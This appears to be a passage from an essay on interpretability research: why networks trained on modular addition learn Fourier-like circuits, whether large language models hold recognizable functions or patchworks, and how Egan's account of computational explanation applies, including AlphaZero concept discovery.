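This shows that training on modular addition does not always lead a unit to one frequency. It is much weaker evidence about complete networks, because a single unit cannot learn the table anyway. Memana concludes that training does not force a single frequency, which is compatible with Fourier structure in larger networks. Weight decay would also change the outcome for the silent unit, whose weights would shrink towards zero because the training examples would no longer affect them.

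### Why general methods displace memorized answers

The growth of single units doesn't explain why the finished network uses waves. In 2023, Morwani and colleagues studied this question using the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. Once a network gets all its training examples right, it can reduce its loss further by widening the margin. If the size of its weights is limited, the best weights are those with the largest margin for their size. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a simplified network with the best weights, each unit has a single frequency.

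Using more frequencies widens the correct answer's lead even if the total strength of the waves stays the same. At modulus 113 and a total strength of 1, going from the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network to all 56 would raise the lead from 0.48 to 1.01. This is consistent with the finding that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every frequency, but it does not explain why transformers use only a few.

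The proof also has two restrictions. Memana notes that it requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, or 448 for modulus 113. He and colleagues note that it uses a non-standard measure of the size of the weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. In a network whose units square their input, doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its effect on the scores by 8 but its penalty by only 4, so stronger units have a smaller penalty relative to their effect. The measure in the proof makes the penalty grow in proportion to the effect.

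In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared circuits that memorize training examples with circuits that follow a general rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. A memorizing circuit must store something new for nearly every training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A circuit that follows the general rule already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same.

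There must then be a critical training set size at which memorizing and the general circuit are equally efficient. As an invented example, suppose that memorizing takes one unit of weight per training example and the general circuit takes 1,000 units however many there are. The critical size is then 1,000 training examples, and above it the general circuit takes less weight. Networks grok if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first, and weight decay then shifts weight to the general circuit.

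To test whether these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed circuits and let training change only their strengths. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, it fell without delay.

Their more impressive evidence is two effects that they predicted before seeing them. First, if a network that has grokked continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, memorization should become more efficient again and the network should lose its accuracy on unseen pairs. They confirmed this and called it ungrokking. Second, some networks trained near the critical size should end with a mixture of both circuits, and one network did settle at a test accuracy of 83 per cent. The theory also explains why Nanda and colleagues' network did not generalize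 from 10 or 20 per cent of the table.

### Do these conditions hold for text?

Some of these conditions partly hold for large language models. Developers commonly use weight decay, and the models see an enormous number of different examples, both of which should favour general methods. However, the efficiency argument compares two circuits that do the same job, and the result depends on how many different cases the job has. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model can easily memorize the last digit of each pair's sum, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have done. Varma and colleagues note that if there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size.

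A language model also gains much less from learning an exact method for sums than a small network trained only on sums. Suppose the answer to a sum makes up one token in every 100,000 of the training text, and an exact method would reduce the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss over all tokens would fall by 0.00002. A rule that works for most common sums gets much of this benefit, so any extra weights the exact method needs would bring only the remainder. In the small network's training data, every example is a sum, and all the examples count equally.

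Nanda and colleagues also trained their network on the same 3,830 pairs 40,000 times, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its text once or a few times. The language model therefore has no comparable period, after learning its examples, when weight decay slowly removes the memorized ones.

Most text lacks the regularity that makes waves suitable. Last digits, hours and months have regular shifts, and models do represent them in circles, but no comparable shift takes each country to the next and each capital to the next. Other regularities may favour other functions, and Wang and colleagues' approach could in principle reveal them. They used it to correctly predict the frequency a network would learn for XOR. But researchers can write down the complete table for XOR, as they can for modular addition.

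Finally, a large model has to use one design for all its tasks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how well one design suits different tasks by forcing a transformer to keep its running vectors at a fixed length, so that only their direction could carry information. This should help with modular arithmetic, because the rotation method needs only directions. With this constraint, accuracy on unseen pairs rose together with training accuracy, without the usual delay, for both addition and multiplication modulo 113.

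The same constraint failed when the task was to combine shuffles of five objects. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but none generalized in the time allowed. Yildirim concludes that no single geometric constraint is likely to speed up learning across something as varied as natural language. The networks might have generalized with more training, and the experiment tested only one constraint. Still, it shows that a design that leads directly to a known function on one task can fail to help on another.

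### The case for patchwork

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that we should expect large models to lack a single function for most of what they do. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" states that deep learning systems typically handle a domain with many disconnected parts, each of which works only in its own region. His example is a network that learned the surface of a doughnut. It got the shape right, including the hole, but built it from many small flat pieces, and nothing in them expresses that a doughnut looks the same when turned about its axis.

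He gives three reasons why such patchworks are the default. Networks are large enough to fit data in many ways, and can even memorize random labels. Training proceeds by small adjustments, so it tends to find local solutions first. Image classifiers, for instance, often learn to use texture or background instead of an object's shape. Once a patchwork fits the training data, the training objective creates little pressure to replace it.

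Freeborn argues that a unified solution can still emerge if something keeps pushing the network towards simplicity and the domain has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Modular addition with weight decay meets both conditions. He suggests that giving each number its own token may also have helped. He contrasts this case with arithmetic in language models, where Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics".

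The contrast is less clear than Freeborn makes it. He says language models break numbers into pieces, which hides their structure, but the models in that study read the numbers in its problems whole. Feucht and colleagues also found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that suggest the rules are less disconnected than "bag of heuristics" implies.

Freeborn's third reason also applies less well to language models than to small networks. A network that has memorized 3,830 pairs can barely reduce its training loss any further. A language model never predicts its text perfectly, so a rule that fails on some inputs keeps adding to the loss, and training keeps adjusting the weights in response. The added loss may be too small to matter for rare inputs, as with the sums above, but this is a weaker reason for patchworks to last than the one Freeborn gives.

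Even if the patchwork hypothesis is right, large models could still contain many known functions. The pieces of a patchwork may be familiar, as they are when a language model adds small numbers. The hypothesis is mainly about how widely each piece applies. It predicts that researchers will need many functions to explain one behaviour, and that knowing one of them will help us little in predicting how the model behaves elsewhere.

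Freeborn also expects that making models larger will not, by itself, remove the patchwork. This prediction is hard to test because larger models are usually also trained on more data, and according to Varma and colleagues, more data makes memorizing less efficient. A fair test would vary model size while keeping the data and training method fixed.

### The case for undiscovered structure

Researchers may also have found few functions in large models because their tools are poor at finding them. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran early video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. They learned very little from this about how the chip works. The concepts that explain it, such as registers and instructions, do not correspond to single transistors.

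Sparse dictionaries may have a similar weakness. Sharkey and colleagues point out that these dictionaries divide a layer's activity into separate directions without explaining how the directions are arranged. A circle needs at least two directions, and its meaning depends on how they relate. An analysis that listed one feature for each of a hundred positions on a circle would miss the rotation, even if it described every feature correctly. Sharkey and colleagues also report that much of what dictionaries fail to reproduce can be predicted from the original activity, so the missing part cannot be pure noise.

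A dictionary's entries depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for a model's refusal of harmful requests, even though the models represented refusal. Dictionaries trained on conversations did have one. Structure was also easy to miss in modular multiplication, where the waves were not visible until Nguyen put the numbers in the order of their logarithms.

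These examples show that a failed search is weak evidence that a function is absent, but they don't show that a function is present wherever a search has failed. Someone who believes that every model is full of hidden programs can blame the tools for any failure, so the belief needs a test that could show it is wrong. One test would be to predict a specific function or basis from the training data before examining the network, then see how often such predictions hold. Wang and colleagues did this for XOR, and Shai and colleagues did it for hidden Markov processes. A series of such predictions for behaviours in language models, with the failures included, would be much better evidence than more examples of success.

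### What researchers look for and publish

Published results are a poor guide to how common recognizable functions are, because researchers usually choose tasks for which they expect an answer. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers divide a network into parts and ask what each part does, from the concept-based approach, in which they start with a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. With the concept-based approach, researchers can find only what they have already thought of. Reverse engineering is less restricted, but a researcher who applies a Fourier transform will notice waves more easily than other patterns.

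The choice of tasks also affects how common recognizable functions seem to be. Researchers study addition, months and weekdays in language models partly because they know what a good method would look like. Few people have a hypothesis about which function a model might compute when it judges whether a letter of complaint sounds too harsh. Although the many studies of modular addition provide a great deal of evidence about that function, they provide hardly any about how common such functions are.

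Publication adds a further bias. Lindsey and colleagues say that the examples in their paper are successes and a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. They present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Few papers report how many prompts the researchers gave up on, so Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried is especially useful.

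Even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the next line, which it ended with that word. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their substitute for the model may have lacked the features that represented the planned word. The same ambiguity would apply to every behaviour that a census failed to explain, so a census could give a lower limit on how common a function is but not a reliable total.

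Researchers could still avoid some of the other problems. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before measuring the effects of suppressing or exchanging them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Researchers could also decide in advance which behaviours to study, for instance by drawing prompts at random from ordinary use, and how closely a function has to match.

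## Must the function be one that people already understood?

Egan's first condition is that people must understand the function independently of its use in explaining the system. If recognizable functions are rare in large models, this condition may exclude most of what goes on inside them. The condition also seems to make explanation depend on which mathematics people happen to know.

### A network in 1700

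The waves in Nguyen's network for multiplying modulo 113 are visible only when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. In 1801, Gauss gave the first complete proof that such an order exists for every prime. Suppose that mathematicians in 1700 had received the network with all its weights written out. They knew about sines, cosines and adding angles, but the 112 numbers would have seemed to lie on the network's circles in no particular order. The network would have given the same answers by the same steps as it does now, but on a strict reading of condition 1, it would have had no function-theoretic explanation for another century.

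Egan could not easily drop this condition. In her reply to Klein, she says that the explanatory benefit depends on people understanding addition, integration and similar functions independently of such models. She describes these functions as standard items in the applied mathematician's toolbox, which changes over time.

Egan accepts that explanation is "typically interest-relative", as in her example of the forest fire. A reply based on this would have to make explanation relative to knowledge as well, because the mathematicians of 1700 might have wanted to know how the network multiplies, just as Nguyen did, and differed only in what they already knew.

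Richmond's view in *How Computation Explains* does cover it. He compares computational explanation to other cases where one field borrows tools from another. Researchers model traffic jams with fluid dynamics, and hospital teams have borrowed methods from Formula 1 pit crews for moving patients from surgery to intensive care. Cognitive scientists likewise borrow from computing because people already know a great deal about algorithms, such as how many steps they take and how they perform on larger inputs, and cognitive scientists have the same questions about the brain. For Richmond, whether a computational explanation is appropriate depends on our goals and on what we currently know about the system. On this view, it is unsurprising that people in 1700 lacked an explanation that required tools they didn't have.

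This makes sense of the dependence on knowledge, as long as condition 3, which says that the system really computes the function, does not depend on what people know. Chirimuuta points out in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* that Egan's mathematical structures track causal relations in the system. Those relations exist whether or not a mathematician has described them. If Nguyen is right that the network adds logarithms, the same network would have added them in 1700.

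The reply is harder to reconcile with Egan's treatment of cognitive content. She excludes "fly" from the theory of the frog because the choice of that word depends on the scientist's purposes. Whether a function is familiar also depends on the scientist, so by the same reasoning familiarity should not be part of the theory either. Egan could agree and say that the theory only states which function the system computes, while familiarity affects how much people can do with that statement. Condition 1 would then describe when a correct theory becomes useful to someone, not whether the theory is correct.

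### Learning the function from the network

The mathematicians of 1700 might also have learned the function from the network itself. Suppose that a network working modulo 7 places the six nonzero numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying by 3 moves each number one place around the circle, and multiplying by 2 moves each number two places. Someone who noticed this could have guessed that the nonzero numbers modulo any prime have such an order, and then tried to prove it.

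With a proof, the researchers would have understood the function and could then have used it to explain the network. This would not meet condition 1 if "independently" means that the understanding has to come first. But Fourier developed his series while studying heat, and people came to understand them independently of that use only a generation later. Egan's account doesn't cover heat flow, which isn't a capacity, but it would be strange if Fourier's explanation had become better merely because other people had found more uses for the mathematics.

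A better requirement is that people can state and check what they know about the function without mentioning the system. A theorem about powers modulo a prime meets it wherever the idea came from. Egan's wording gives this some support, since she values the function as an object that can be "decoupled" from the environment and the task.

Knowing the relevant mathematics is also not enough to recognize it in a network. When Furuta and colleagues examined networks that multiply, they saw no clear pattern in the frequencies, even though the mathematics they needed, discrete logarithms, had been in textbooks for generations.

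### A familiar parser with additions

Egan makes an exception to condition 1. Theorists have to start with functions they know, and then revise them to fit the data. Sometimes the revised function no longer resembles the original, and they can describe it only by a rule specific to the task. Her example, in a footnote, is Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of language processing.

Marcus started from an LR(k) parser, a standard computer science tool for working out the grammatical structure of a string of symbols. It reads from left to right and may look up to k symbols ahead before grouping what it has read. In 2 + 3 × 4, a parser that has reached the 3 can check the next symbol, find the multiplication sign and avoid grouping 2 + 3. English is harder to parse this way because a phrase like "Have the guests who arrived late" could begin an order ("eat in the kitchen") or a question ("eaten yet?"),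 and any number of words may come before the one that shows which it is. Egan says that observed features of human linguistic competence dictated Marcus's additions to the standard parser.

Even so, not every task-specific rule will do. A network's weights are a task-specific rule too, and they meet conditions 2 and 3 more fully than any formula. Adding a description of the task and a standard for right answers would satisfy conditions 4 and 5. Yet someone can have all the weights without understanding the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the paradox of the field. Only condition 1 excludes the weights, so any exception to it needs another requirement that excludes them.

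Anyone who has studied parsing understands Marcus's starting point, and facts about how people use language justify each addition. Some accounts of small networks also start with a familiar function and add to it. Von Oswald and colleagues began with gradient descent and added a correction for the curvature of the error. The networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* follow the pizza formula with a second wave added, which helps most where the formula is weakest. Neither result is a textbook function, but a reader who knows the textbook function can see what changed and why.

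An account of a language model's circuit could also qualify as an explanation by starting from known functions and adding to them. For small sums, the known functions would be addition modulo 2, 5 and 10 and a rough estimate of size. The account would also include whatever tilts GPT-J slightly toward smaller numbers, a bias that researchers have measured but not yet explained.

### When a description is no better than the weights

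Each addition makes the description longer, and eventually it is too long to be useful. The description should be shorter than a table of the network's answers, since being shorter than the weights is very easy. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 160,000 weights even without its attention layer, while a table of its answers has only 12,769 entries. Suppose a rule for the network came with a list of exceptions, each giving two inputs and an answer. With more than about 4,250 exceptions, the list would contain more numbers than the table, and the rule would be useless as a summary.

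A table of a language model's inputs and outputs would be too long to write out, so an explanation's length has to be compared with the number of weights. By that standard, Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue is extremely short, covering about 3,200 neurons in a model with 8 billion weights. But 3,200 small rules are still too many for a person to reason with, and if a computer has to run them, it could run the model instead. Feucht and colleagues improved on this for 28 of the most important neurons by sorting them into six groups by period.

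An addition's predictions matter more than its length. Marcus's additions would be of little interest if each one handled a single sentence. A correction for curvature applies to every problem the network receives, including those nobody used to work out the correction. Researchers could check whether additions to the description of a large model's circuit apply this broadly by writing them from one set of prompts and testing them on another, then testing them again after removing or swapping parts of the model. If an addition helps only on the prompts that suggested it, the description is starting to turn back into a table of recorded data.

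The catalogue of neurons passes at least part of this test, because no one could have predicted from a record of answers alone what switching neurons off would do.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to learn something unfamiliar from a network comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of its internal representations nevertheless correspond to concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

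AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it judged worse. They treated a concept as a vector v in the network's activity, z, and required that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ

for every step t, where the plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign marks the worse line that branches off at step j. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Among the vectors that satisfy all these constraints, they chose the one whose coordinates have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so presumably the preferred line has to win by some margin.)

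Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network to compare AlphaZero's own games with those of grandmasters. In two of the later layers, AlphaZero's games produced activity that varied in more independent directions than the human games did, so they searched those layers for vectors. They kept a vector only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from the human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that a second AI program, shown positions that illustrate the vector's concept, improved faster at playing such positions. A random vector should give no such improvement.

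In one of the resulting positions, White can attack a weakened king by capturing with a rook, which most players would do. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

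They then tested four of the world's leading grandmasters on positions of this kind, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again. The results suggest that the grandmasters became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It's also unclear how new the concepts were. A concept can be missing from a sample of human games without being unknown to the players, and Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. In that respect, they resemble Marcus's parser.

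Even if the grandmasters learned something new, they gained a skill, which showed in the moves they chose, and not a function in the sense that condition 1 requires. Somebody who understands integration can state the rule, prove things about it and apply it to water tanks as well as eyes. The study produced no rule that another person could check without a chessboard and AlphaZero. A grandmaster's correct prediction of a move also doesn't explain why AlphaZero chose it.

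Schut and colleagues say they avoided the need for new language by relying on the champions' ability to pick up patterns from examples, but that teaching such concepts in other fields may require it. To complete the explanation, someone would have to state the skill as a rule, establish something about the rule independently of AlphaZero, and then use it to predict how the program plays or how it would play if its internal activity were changed.

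### Accounts that do not require a familiar function

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to compress the network's behaviour and to match its activity step by step, in enough detail to run as a program. They do not require the algorithm to be familiar, so they would accept a short, faithful program for a function without a name. Egan would accept such a function only if it had developed from something familiar. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject an account that gave the right function and left the algorithm open, whereas Egan thinks such an account already explains something.

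Compression alone does not give understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. They therefore count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand, which depends on the audience. The first program that MIPS extracted for adding the last five numbers in a list shows why this limit is needed. It was short and always right, but it made no sense to a reader until a change of coordinates turned it into a familiar procedure.

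Richmond's account still requires familiar tools, but it counts more things as computational tools, including wiring diagrams, neural networks and algorithms of any kind. He doesn't ask whether the system literally computes. He would probably accept the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because looking up one item and using the result to look up another is as familiar to programmers as the trigonometric identities are to mathematicians. For Egan, this explanation has no interesting mathematical function at its centre, and terms such as "Texas" belong to the gloss. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* opposes her on this point, though only for parts of neuroscience. If its argument extends to language models, what the features represent would be part of the explanation.

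Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could come to understand the function, rather than requiring that they already do. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize. They think mechanistic interpretability could not succeed unless this were true. The chess study supports the conjecture only weakly. Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that their second program could not learn, and these would have included the concepts most likely to count against the conjecture.
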